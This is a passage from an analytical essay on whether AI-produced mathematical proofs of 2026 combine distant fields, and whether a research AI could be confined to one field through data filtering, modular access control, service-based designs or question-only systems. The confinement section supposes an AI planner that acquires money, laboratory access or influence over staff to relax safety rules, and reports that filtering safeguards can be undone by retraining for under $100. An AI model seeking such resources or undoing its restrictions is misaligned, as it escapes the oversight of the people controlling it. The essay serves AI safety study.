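Why did nobody find the proof earlier? Bloom lists four things that a mathematician would have needed to do:

- spend significant time on the problem;
- seriously try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős had always believed;
- think it worthwhile to try other number fields;
- know enough about towers of number fields to see that existing theory could finish the job.

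Only the last of these is simply a matter of knowing another field. Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist, had that knowledge and briefly looked for a counterexample of this kind. He considered number fields of increasing degree, but found the idea "very scary" because there are so many ways to set up the construction that it is hard to keep track of them. Sawin adds that in any single number field, the natural version of the argument gives exactly Erdős's bound. Someone who tried a few number fields would have seen no sign that changing the field could help.

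Melanie Matchett Wood believes the right group of experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they later spent reading the model's proof. But nobody had a reason to bring them together before the proof existed. Arul Shankar, who read the model's record of its reasoning, reports that the model tried ideas from a wide range of mathematics and spent most of its effort on counterexamples. Its advantage therefore seems to have come partly from its broad knowledge and partly from being able to spend effort on an approach that looked unpromising.

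Wood also complains that the model's paper doesn't properly cite closely related work. This matters for extending the large citation studies to AI. Those studies use a paper's reference list to measure how far apart its sources are, but an AI-written list may leave out the literature the proof depends on.

### A new code for an old problem

The Unique Games Conjecture is about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. Suppose we have many equations of the form

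x_i − x_j = b_ij (mod p)

where "mod p" means that only the remainder after dividing by p counts. Each equation links two variables, and choosing a value for one fixes the other, which is why the games are called unique. The conjecture says that even if some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations, it is NP-hard to find one that satisfies just 1%. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

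In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof about a conjecture that Dana Moshkovitz has worked on since about 2009. In *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reproduces the summary of Moshkovitz's lecture on the proof. Moshkovitz thinks of the proof's innovation as "a new code construction".

A code here is a way of rewriting a possible solution as a much longer, highly redundant string, so that a test can detect most errors by reading only a few positions. Earlier attempts to prove the conjecture used two well-known codes, the Long Code and the Hadamard Code, but the limitations of each blocked progress. Moshkovitz calls the new code "Hadamard with a noise test", which suggests that it builds on a code researchers were already using. The other ingredients Moshkovitz singles out are small technical devices, such as a simple quadratic expression that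 behaves like a linear one.

Nothing in Moshkovitz's summary points to a distant field. Complexity theorists adopted codes from communications engineering decades ago, so people had already made that connection. The new code also does what two older codes couldn't. This better fits the view that breakthroughs replace tools within a field than the view that they combine distant fields.

Gowers was relieved that the unit distance disproof was a counterexample, because a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed a major new idea, and he would have found an AI that could supply one more disturbing. Five months later, the Unique Games proof included a new construction. AI systems can apparently do more than find existing tools and apply them in new areas.

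### Tools from the same literature

The conjecture that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009 came out of quantum computing, but it is a statement about polynomials. Let p be a polynomial of degree d that takes n bits as input and always gives a value between 0 and 1. The influence of bit i is the average squared change in p when that bit flips:

Inf_i(p) = average of (p(x) − p(x with bit i flipped))²

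The conjecture is that if the degree d is small and p varies a reasonable amount, at least one bit must have substantial influence. In a majority vote with many voters, the outcome still varies as much as it does with few, but each vote has very little influence. This is consistent with the conjecture because the polynomial that describes such a vote has a high degree.

The biggest leap between subjects in this case came before any AI was involved. In 1998, Robert Beals and colleagues showed that if a quantum algorithm reads its input T times, its chance of answering "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the input bits. Aaronson and Ambainis realised that a classical computer could then imitate the algorithm on most inputs by reading the most influential bit, fixing its value, and repeating until the polynomial is almost constant. If their conjecture is true, this doesn't take too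 many steps. Experts on polynomials could therefore work on a question about quantum computers, and Aaronson says some of them barely cared about the quantum part.

Turturean (2026), in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, shows that some bit always has an influence of at least

c × Var(p)^(5/2) / d⁶

where Var(p) is the variance of p and c is a constant. David Turturean works at the startup Physical Superintelligence, and the mathematics came from many instances of an unreleased Anthropic model that worked together. Within a system that Turturean built, the instances searched for existing ideas, proposed new ones, combined and tested them, and supervised other instances.

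The run's timeline is unusually good evidence of where the ideas came from. Before proposing any of the main statements, the model instances found an inequality by David Reimer in the literature, along with a lemma behind it and a related inequality by Jeff Kahn, Michael Saks and Clifford Smyth. They then set themselves the goal of adapting these results to "fractional certificates". An ordinary certificate is a set of input bits that is enough to determine a function's value, and a fractional one assigns weights to the bits instead of selecting a set. The first complete proof came on the third day.

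None of this was far from the original problem. Reimer's inequality comes from probability and combinatorics, but Kahn, Saks and Smyth had already used a version of it on a question about random oracles, the kind of question that helped motivate Aaronson and Ambainis. Shachar Lovett and Jiapeng Zhang had connected the conjecture with fractional certificates in 2023. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) explains the proof for experts and relates each main step to earlier work in the analysis of Boolean functions and in probabilistic combinatorics.

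Lovett and Zhang's plan could not have worked as stated because it relied on a conjecture that turns out to be false. The successful proof uses an inequality that averages over the sizes of the certificates instead of depending on the largest one. A few inputs have extremely large certificates, which would ruin a bound based on the worst case. The proof substantially improves on the earlier plan but stays within the same line of research.

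The most surprising step is algebraic. The proof needs to match the members of a set with each other in a way that satisfies several constraints. An obvious approach, taking any matching that meets some of the constraints and repairing it to meet the rest, can fail because some matchings can't be repaired. The proof instead adds up all the matchings, some with a plus sign and some with a minus sign, and this sum is the determinant of a matrix. Every matching left after the cancellation can be repaired. Blanc and colleagues call this step "magical" and know of no simpler alternative.

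Determinants come from linear algebra, which almost every mathematician learns as an undergraduate. The step was hard to find because nobody expected a determinant to help, and linear algebra's distance from the problem had little to do with it. Distance between fields is therefore a poor measure of an AI proof's originality, as it was for the prize-winning physics papers.

### What the successes leave out

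We can't tell from three cases how often AI proofs draw on distant fields, and some do not. Scientific American describes an OpenAI proof in which the model "just followed and combined methods humans had tried before" and got slightly more out of them. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects more such cases, because experts and students may avoid a problem once it has a reputation for being hard.

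The problems that AI systems work on are not a random sample either. Much of the early work used the Erdős problems, which Bloom had collected on a website. According to Quanta Magazine, they are mostly in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which have proved easier for language models than other areas of mathematics. A team led by Google DeepMind used an AI system to examine 700 conjectures listed there as open. The system solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine others. Wide reading clearly helped, but more often to find existing answers than to connect two fields.

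A better estimate would cover all the problems given to a system, including those it failed to solve, and how far from each problem's field its attempts ranged. If the system tried tools from distant fields on every problem, a few successes with them would not show that they work better than familiar tools. Wood similarly points out that the unit distance proof doesn't show how often AI systems have claimed to prove something and been wrong.

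Even the unit distance disproof would look like work from one field in a classification that treats mathematics as a single category.

### Ideas generated on request

Outside mathematics, some researchers have asked AI systems directly for cross-field ideas and had experts judge the results. Gu and Krenn (2026) ran the largest such test, described in *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs*. They built a network of 123,128 scientific concepts, linking two concepts if they appeared together in the title or abstract of any of 58 million papers. They then had GPT-4, a general language model, propose joint projects for pairs of researchers at the Max Planck Society, a large German research organisation. They asked it for a "creative and surprising scientific project" that would bring the two researchers' fields together.

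One member of each pair rated the idea from 1 (not interesting) to 5 (very interesting), without knowing who the other was. In total, 110 research group leaders rated 4,451 ideas. The average rating was 2.40 and the most common was 1, but about a quarter of the ideas received a 4 or 5.

Ratings fell as the distance between the two researchers' work grew, but the trend was weak for individual ideas. The rank correlation was −0.22, so distance accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the rankings. The trend looks much stronger if we sort the ideas by distance into 50 groups and average the ratings in each. Distance then explains 73% of the variation between the averages.

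This doesn't show that distant combinations make worse ideas. When the proposed collaborator works in a distant field, the idea is also further from the rater's own work, and Gu and Krenn point out that their design can't separate the two effects. The group leaders may have preferred ideas about subjects they already worked on. Wang and colleagues found something similar for published papers, where highly novel combinations did well in other fields but had no significant advantage in their own. Ratings from people in both fields might help separate the effects, though a rater's interest is only a rough guide to whether a project would succeed.

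In a small comparison, the models' ideas scored about the same as those of doctoral students. Seven students wrote 148 ideas for six of the group leaders, all in areas related to physics, with ten minutes for each idea and no internet access. Their ideas averaged 2.47, against 2.50 for GPT-4 and 2.58 for the newer GPT-5.2, and the differences are well within the margin of error. Both models are older than the ones behind the three proofs, so the comparison is weak evidence of what current systems could do.

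The study also compared general and specialised systems. In one version, GPT-4 had to build a project around pairs of concepts from Gu and Krenn's network that a specialised neural network predicted would lead to highly cited work. In another, GPT-4 received only the titles of the two researchers' recent papers. The average ratings were 2.35 with the chosen concepts and 2.41 with titles alone, so the specialised help made no clear difference.

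The researchers then tested how well each kind of system could predict which ideas people would rate highly. A small neural network trained on the ratings and the concept network ranked a randomly chosen high-rated idea above a lower-rated one 63% of the time. GPT-4o, a general model that was given none of the ratings, did so 67% of the time. But 49% of the specialised network's top five picks had received high ratings, compared with 46% of GPT-4o's, so neither approach is clearly better on this task.

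### Searching where scientists don't look

Other systems search for connections that people are likely to miss, an idea older than language models. The information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one body of research linked thick blood to Raynaud's disorder, which restricts blood flow to the fingers and toes, while another showed that fish oil thins blood. Few researchers were likely to know both. Swanson suggested that fish oil might relieve the disorder, and experiments later supported this.

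Sourati and Evans (2021), in *Accelerating science with human versus alien artificial intelligences*, turned this into a general method. Their system builds a network of researchers, materials and the properties people want from those materials, such as the ability to turn heat into electricity, and then takes random walks through it. A walk might start at a property, move to a paper about it, then to one of the paper's authors, and then to a material that author has studied elsewhere. If many walks connect a property with a material, some scientist will probably think of testing the material for that property.

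Including the researchers roughly doubled the system's accuracy in predicting future discoveries about energy-related materials, and raised its accuracy by 43% in predicting new uses for existing drugs. Almost all published discoveries were close to the relevant property in the network, which suggests that scientists mostly find what their experience and contacts lead them to.

The system can also favour candidates that scientists would probably miss. It scores each candidate for scientific plausibility and for how unlikely scientists are to think of it, and a number called β sets the balance between the two scores. Positive values favour the candidates scientists would probably miss, negative values favour those they would probably find anyway, and at β = 0 only plausibility counts. As β rose, candidates became less likely to appear in later papers, but separate estimates of their physical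 or biological promise stayed high for all but the strangest.

These estimates came from simulations and data on proteins, not from laboratory tests of the proposed candidates. Still, they are evidence that scientists leave promising areas unexplored, partly because of how fields are organised. They also show that a person can set the same system to stay close to existing research or move away from it.

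### How researchers use AI

In practice, most researchers seem to choose the first option. *Risky Business* (Musser, 2026) describes a January 2026 *Nature* study in which James Evans and colleagues used a language model to identify which of 41 million papers involved AI. Scientists who used AI published more than three times as many papers as those who didn't, and their careers advanced faster. But AI use favoured established areas over exploring new ones.

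Evans also co-wrote the study of systems that avoid the crowd. That study shows what a system can do when its designers tell it to look elsewhere, so it is compatible with the finding about what happens when millions of researchers use AI for their own purposes. A scientist who needs results soon will probably apply AI to a topic with plenty of data and a clear measure of success, and most such topics are well established. The biologist Carl Bergstrom, whom Musser interviewed, thinks AI adds to the pressure on junior scientists to behave in ways that conflict with scientific rigour.

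Individual researchers can also broaden their work while science as a whole narrows. Suppose a hundred scientists in a hundred specialties all start using AI on the same three popular topics. Each may have entered a new field, but together they now study far fewer topics. Studies of individual papers or careers would show a lot of movement between fields but not the overall narrowing.

The tripling of output doesn't show that AI made people more productive, since prolific scientists may have been quicker to adopt it. The data also predate the proofs of 2026. An AI that researchers use to analyse data within a project affects the choice of topic differently from one that works through a long list of problems by itself.

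Even in mathematics, people choose which problems these systems work on. Litt observes that the best autonomous results have come from running AI on entire lists of problems, giving them far more attention than human mathematicians could. But someone has to write the list, and developers prefer problems whose answers are easy to check. In another project, a Google DeepMind team tried only the 353 open Erdős problems that someone had already translated into formal logic, and its system solved nine.

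AI results can also encourage people to cross between fields. After the unit distance disproof, Bloom and three other mathematicians used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about how slowly the sums and products of a set of real numbers can grow. Bloom expects many number theorists to look for other problems in discrete geometry. Sawin has already found serious obstacles to using the same method on two of the most obvious candidates, the number of distinct distances between points in a plane and the unit distance problem in three dimensions.

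## Does crossing fields for ideas mean that an AI cannot be confined to one field?

The conclusion of the argument about AI systems is that a system optimised for research success cannot be confined to one field. A developer could try to confine it by limiting what it has learned (knowledge), what it can do well (competence) or what it can affect (actions). A limit on one of these can leave the others in place. For example, a retired surgeon has no access to an operating theatre and may no longer operate well, but still knows anatomy.

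### The case that research ability spreads

In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky defined intelligence as efficient optimisation across domains. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but neither can do the other's work. A person who has watched both can build a dam with a honeycomb structure for strength. The computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, but it could only play chess. If the rules had let Kasparov win by any means, he could have knocked the machine off the table, and Deep Blue could not have foreseen or resisted this.

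On this view, crossing domains is part of being intelligent, not just a habit of successful researchers. Yudkowsky accepted that no mind could do well in every conceivable universe, and that people are better at throwing spears than at programming. But he thought people could learn almost any domain that is reasonably simple and follows laws, which would include most of science.

Yudkowsky, known for his pessimism about averting an AI catastrophe (Alignment Newsletter, 2022), took this further in 2021 dialogues with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. He argued that very difficult work requires a system to forecast consequences, notice obstacles and search for ways around them. These skills are not specific to chemistry or any other field. If developers keep selecting systems that solve harder research problems, they will therefore end up with general planners, even if they only wanted the research.

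This argument doesn't depend on citation studies, because the number of fields a hit paper cites is little evidence of whether the work behind it required general planning. A researcher can borrow an equation from another field without planning anything outside the laboratory, and work that cites only its own field might still require general planning.

Ngo was less sure that hard tasks need such general systems. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* (2021) starts from the observation that AI has solved several "grand challenges", including chess, with systems far less general than people had expected to need. Yudkowsky also used a chess computer as an example, but to show what a narrow system lacks. They disagreed about whether research, like chess, will turn out to be possible with narrow systems.

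The AI proofs of 2026 came from language models with very broad training, which fits Yudkowsky's view. But developers train these models broadly to sell them for many purposes, so the proofs don't show that a narrower system would have failed.

### Confining knowledge

By Varga's count, most citations go outside a paper's own subject category, so a system trained on only one category's papers would lack most of the work they cite. This suggests that knowledge from other fields is useful, but it doesn't show how much of it is essential or whether a developer could keep it out of a system. If fields are nearly decomposable, as Simon's work suggests, removing one from a system's knowledge should noticeably weaken its grasp of neighbouring fields and have little effect on more distant ones.

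In filtering experiments, researchers test this directly by removing a subject from a language model's training text and measuring what the model can still do. Most of these researchers want to stop models that anyone can download from helping people make weapons, but they often remove medicine as a harmless substitute for weapons-related subjects.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered medicine out of language models' training data while trying to keep biology. They removed individual tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model processes, instead of whole documents. Their largest model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored near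 chance on two sets of medical exam questions. In one answer, it misidentified bone cysts as a type of bacteria. It scored slightly worse than normal in biology, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed the most medical fifth of their training text. They also tried adding what they call suppression, which means that after every fifty ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The table shows results for their largest models, which have about a billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The first three columns of figures give the increase in error on the correct answers to test questions, compared with a model trained on all the text.

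| Method | Medicine | Biology | Other subjects | Medical tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 | 0.10 million |
| Filtering and suppression | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 | 2.09 million |

Filtering alone did about a third as much damage to biology as to medicine, and hardly any to other subjects. This is roughly what we would expect from near-decomposability. Suppression made medicine about twenty times slower to relearn, but relearning still took only 2.09 million tokens, or 0.01% of the text in the original training. "Relearning" here means predicting medical articles as well as the unfiltered model does, which is far short of being able to practise medicine.

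Removing neighbouring subjects along with a field from an AI's training data damages more of its knowledge, and may not make the field much harder to relearn. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Wikipedia. One filter removed only biology articles, and the other also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The wider filter left the model knowing less biology, but it did disproportionate damage to the neighbouring subjects. With either filter, the models did slightly better on general knowledge such as history and geography, because they spent more of their training on it. Relearning biology took 85 million tokens after the narrow filter and 92 million after the wider one, an increase of only about 8%.

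Knowledge may be easier to confine in larger models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found that as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, filtering increasingly reduced their performance on the removed subjects, while its effect on other subjects stayed small.

Specialised models show a similar pattern. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models on protein sequences instead of ordinary text and left out proteins from viruses. This made the largest models clearly worse at predicting viral proteins, with almost no change for other proteins. But the loss was uneven. One family, the retroviruses, accounted for about 77.5% of the lost ability to predict viral sequences in the largest model.

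As the protein models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered ones became much better at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins. The filtered ones, which weren't trained on viral proteins, improved 36% as much, presumably because viral proteins follow many of the same physical rules as other proteins. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this kind of inference from harmless data as an unsolved problem, and it is also unclear whether larger models will need more extensive filtering.

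### Relearning and looking things up

Filtering a subject out of a model's training data is much harder to undo than training a finished model to refuse questions or forget the subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of such text, over ten times as much as models with other safeguards could withstand. They showed no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

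But retraining is cheap. Maiwald's team restored the lost abilities of their largest protein model with at most about $80 of computing time. They estimate that someone who had the right text and knew how to use it could undo the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100.

These retraining tests are designed with outside attackers in mind. A developer who keeps a research system on its own computers can prevent outsiders from retraining it. The system could then recover the missing field this way only by retraining itself or persuading someone to retrain it.

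The ability to look things up is a bigger problem for confining a research system to one field. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer to a question, the models used it and performed well. A system with a search engine can therefore draw on a field that was missing from its training. Removing the search engine would solve this, but a researcher who can't look anything up is at a serious disadvantage.

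Nearly all these experiments remove one subject and keep the rest, whereas confining a system to one field means removing everything else. If each removal damages the neighbouring subjects, removing all a field's neighbours could do a lot of damage to the field itself. Nobody has measured that damage for a general language model. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that sufficiently large and well-trained models benefit even from documents with their words shuffled, which is another reason to expect confinement to do harm. That finding is about poor-quality text, though, so it doesn't show what a chemistry system would gain from reading good work in economics.

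Some AI systems are confined to a single subject. Protein models are useful for research, though their training data contains no economics, or even any English. But they do only a few parts of a biologist's job. Yudkowsky and Ngo disagreed about whether a system with such narrow training could do the whole job.

### Confining competence

The pivot penalty suggests that people's competence is more closely tied to their field than their ideas are. A person can use a field with a team's help, without becoming good at it.

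It is less clear that this holds for language models. In the open-book test, the models lacked the facts but could still read a difficult passage and reason about it, so supplying the facts was enough to restore their performance. Skills such as reading, statistics and experimental design apply to almost any subject. If a system needs them to be good at chemistry, its developer can't remove them to make it bad at biology. A lack of facts may still limit the system, as it limited the filtered models when they had no passage to read.

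The engineer Eric Drexler thinks advanced AI doesn't need to put all this competence in one system. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes AI systems as products of research and development that perform tasks for people. *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research* (Lee, 2021) summarises each system as a service that delivers bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. A service could be far better than any person at its own task and useless at everything else.

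In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, slides for a 2019 talk, Drexler describes research and development as "a bunch of tasks to automate". On his account, once AI can do those tasks, people can use it to develop new services whenever they need them, so the whole collection is generally intelligent even if no single service is. In EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), a transcript of an earlier talk, he treats AI agents as one kind of product that this technology can supply, not as its centre.

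A collection of services could combine distant fields much as a team of human specialists does. One service might propose chemical compounds, another might choose which to test, and a third might check the results. But someone still has to notice that a problem in chemistry needs a tool from statistics, which is also the weak point in Jones's account of teams. Relying on people to notice this may slow the research down, while an AI planner would need the breadth that the separate services were supposed to make unnecessary. Developers also have a commercial incentive to build broader systems, since many people would pay for one that they could tell to earn money and then leave alone.

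A developer could also train a single system to stop in unfamiliar situations. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes an agent that learns one task from human feedback and halts if a situation is too different from its training. That would limit what it does outside its task, even if it had the skill to continue. But research often leads to situations nobody has seen before, so a strict threshold would stop the agent just when the work became interesting, while a lenient one might not stop it soon enough.

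Another option is to build a broad model and switch parts of it off. Roland and colleagues added separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a programming language to a model with 800 million parameters, and trained each module mainly on its own subject. Removing a module had about the same effect as never training the model on that subject. A developer could therefore train one broad model and restrict which modules each user can access.

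*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* criticises the habit of ranking AI systems on a single line from narrow to general to superintelligent. If there is no such line, we can't tell from a system's great research ability alone how good it will be at, for example, negotiation. Yudkowsky's argument requires a closer link between the two abilities, which he supports by claiming that both depend on the same kind of planning.

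### Confining action: a battery material

Suppose an AI system is looking for a better electrolyte, the material that carries ions between the electrodes of a battery. It predicts how well each candidate conducts and recommends one for chemists to test next. The obvious choice is the candidate with the highest prediction. But statisticians have developed rules that also give credit for uncertainty, such as

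score = μ + κσ

where μ is the predicted conductivity, σ is the standard deviation of the prediction and κ sets how much uncertainty counts. Say candidate A has a predicted conductivity of 10 with a standard deviation of 1, while candidate B has 9 with a standard deviation of 4. If κ is 1, A scores 11 and B scores 13. The system recommends B, because B could turn out to be much better than A.

The system has now borrowed a method from statistics. Its knowledge has crossed a field boundary, and it needs some competence in statistics to use the method properly. A paper about the result might cite an atypical pair of journals. But the system's output is still the name of a compound, and only chemists act on it, so nothing outside chemistry has changed.

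For the system's actions to spread, it would need something more:

- **Money.** With a budget, it could buy materials or computing time, or pay a contractor, and so affect other businesses.
- **Laboratory access.** If it controlled the equipment, it could make compounds that no chemist had approved, some of which might be toxic or catch fire.
- **Influence over people.** If it could write to staff and funders, it might persuade them to drop other projects or relax a safety rule.

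None of these comes with the scoring rule. The developer could supply them, and many would be tempted to, since a system that orders its own materials and runs its own tests would save time. The system could also try to get them for itself, which worries people who share Yudkowsky's view, because a good planner aiming for the best possible battery would find that more money and laboratory time would help. But this can happen only if the system aims at a result in the world instead of just answering the question, and has some way to reach people or equipment. Those are the conditions to check when judging whether its actions will stay in chemistry, since knowledge of statistics is a poor guide to either.

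Citation studies provide little evidence about whether an AI's actions can be confined to one field, because they don't track effects. A product of chemistry can have effects far outside chemistry, as chlorofluorocarbons did, and a successful battery could change mining and transport. Limiting what a system does therefore doesn't limit the consequences of its designs, although people would still have to decide to manufacture those designs.

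### Science without agents or human models

Hubinger also examines "STEM AI", which would be trained only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Its developers would use tools that inspect a model's internal workings to check that it wasn't reasoning about anything else. The system could still combine chemistry with statistics, since both are among the permitted subjects. It would lack a detailed model of human beings, so it should be much worse at deceiving or persuading them.

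Hubinger saw two main problems with confining a model to science. The model might still create another model that considers other subjects, so the restriction isn't enough by itself. And a system that can't think about people can't help make other AI systems safe for people. It could speed up technology, including the technology for building more powerful AI, without matching progress on safety.

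The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a different restriction in 2025. Their "Scientist AI" would develop theories to explain what it observes and use them to answer questions, estimating its uncertainty. It would have no goals of its own. It could know about every field, including psychology and economics, because the proposal limits only its actions. If it could be built, it would show that a system can draw on many fields without acting in many fields.

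A question-answering system can still become part of a system that acts. A user could ask which step is most likely to achieve a goal, take that step and ask again, or write a short program to do this automatically. The developer would have to prevent this separately.

Ngo raised a similar possibility in the 2021 dialogues, that an AI might state plans without carrying them out. Yudkowsky thought this would help only a little, because a plan that people follow without understanding it can be dangerous even if the system that wrote it does nothing else. The danger depends on what people can check. Chemists can make a gram of a new electrolyte and test it before anyone builds a factory, but there is no comparable test for a plan to reorganise a whole industry. Having people check and carry out an AI's proposals should therefore work better for new materials than for large-scale strategies.

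### What a narrow system would lose

If the findings about papers written by humans also applied to AI, we could use them to estimate how much research performance an AI would lose by being confined to one field.

If every paper with tail novelty in the data from Uzzi and colleagues were replaced by an equally conventional paper without it, the overall hit rate would fall from 5.03% to about 3.96%, a loss of roughly a fifth. The same calculation for first-time journal pairs, using the results from Wang and colleagues, gives a much smaller loss because such pairs are rare. The estimate for a system limited to one subdiscipline comes from Larivière and colleagues.

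| What the system gives up | Estimated loss |
|---|---|
| Atypical combinations of journals | About 21% of papers in the top 5% |
| First-time combinations of journals | About 2% of papers in the top 1% |
| All subdisciplines but one | About 34% of citations |

These losses would matter to a developer in a competitive market, but they are far from a collapse. The estimates also depend on unusual combinations causing the extra citations, which the studies don't establish, so the true losses could be much lower. But papers without atypical pairs often cite several fields, so a system with access to only one field would lose more than the first row shows.

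Confining an AI might even involve no loss in some fields. Like specialist mathematicians after the Soviet collapse, a narrow system might do well where new results arrive quickly but fall behind where they arrive slowly.

Comparing AI with people could understate or overstate the value of breadth to an AI. A machine that can learn a second field without getting worse at the first could gain more from breadth than people do, and would lose more from being confined. But a machine can also try far more combinations within a single field than a person can, which might make distant ideas less necessary. Citations also don't measure whether a battery works, so a narrow system could produce an excellent electrolyte and a paper that hardly anyone outside chemistry reads.

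People can also make up for some of the narrowness. A chemist who knows the statistical rule can give it to the system, as members of a human team share methods with each other. But someone has to notice that the method is relevant, and when an AI works through thousands of problems, often nobody will be watching closely enough to see it.

How much usefulness is lost also depends on where the developer draws the boundary. Hubinger thought that confining a system to science and engineering could severely limit its uses, but also that an AI doing purely scientific work, such as curing major diseases, might bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI. Confining a system to chemistry alone would limit it more. In the battery example, a system without statistics would recommend candidate A and might need many more tests to find the best material. Knowing the statistical rule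 would not give the system any more access to money, equipment or people.
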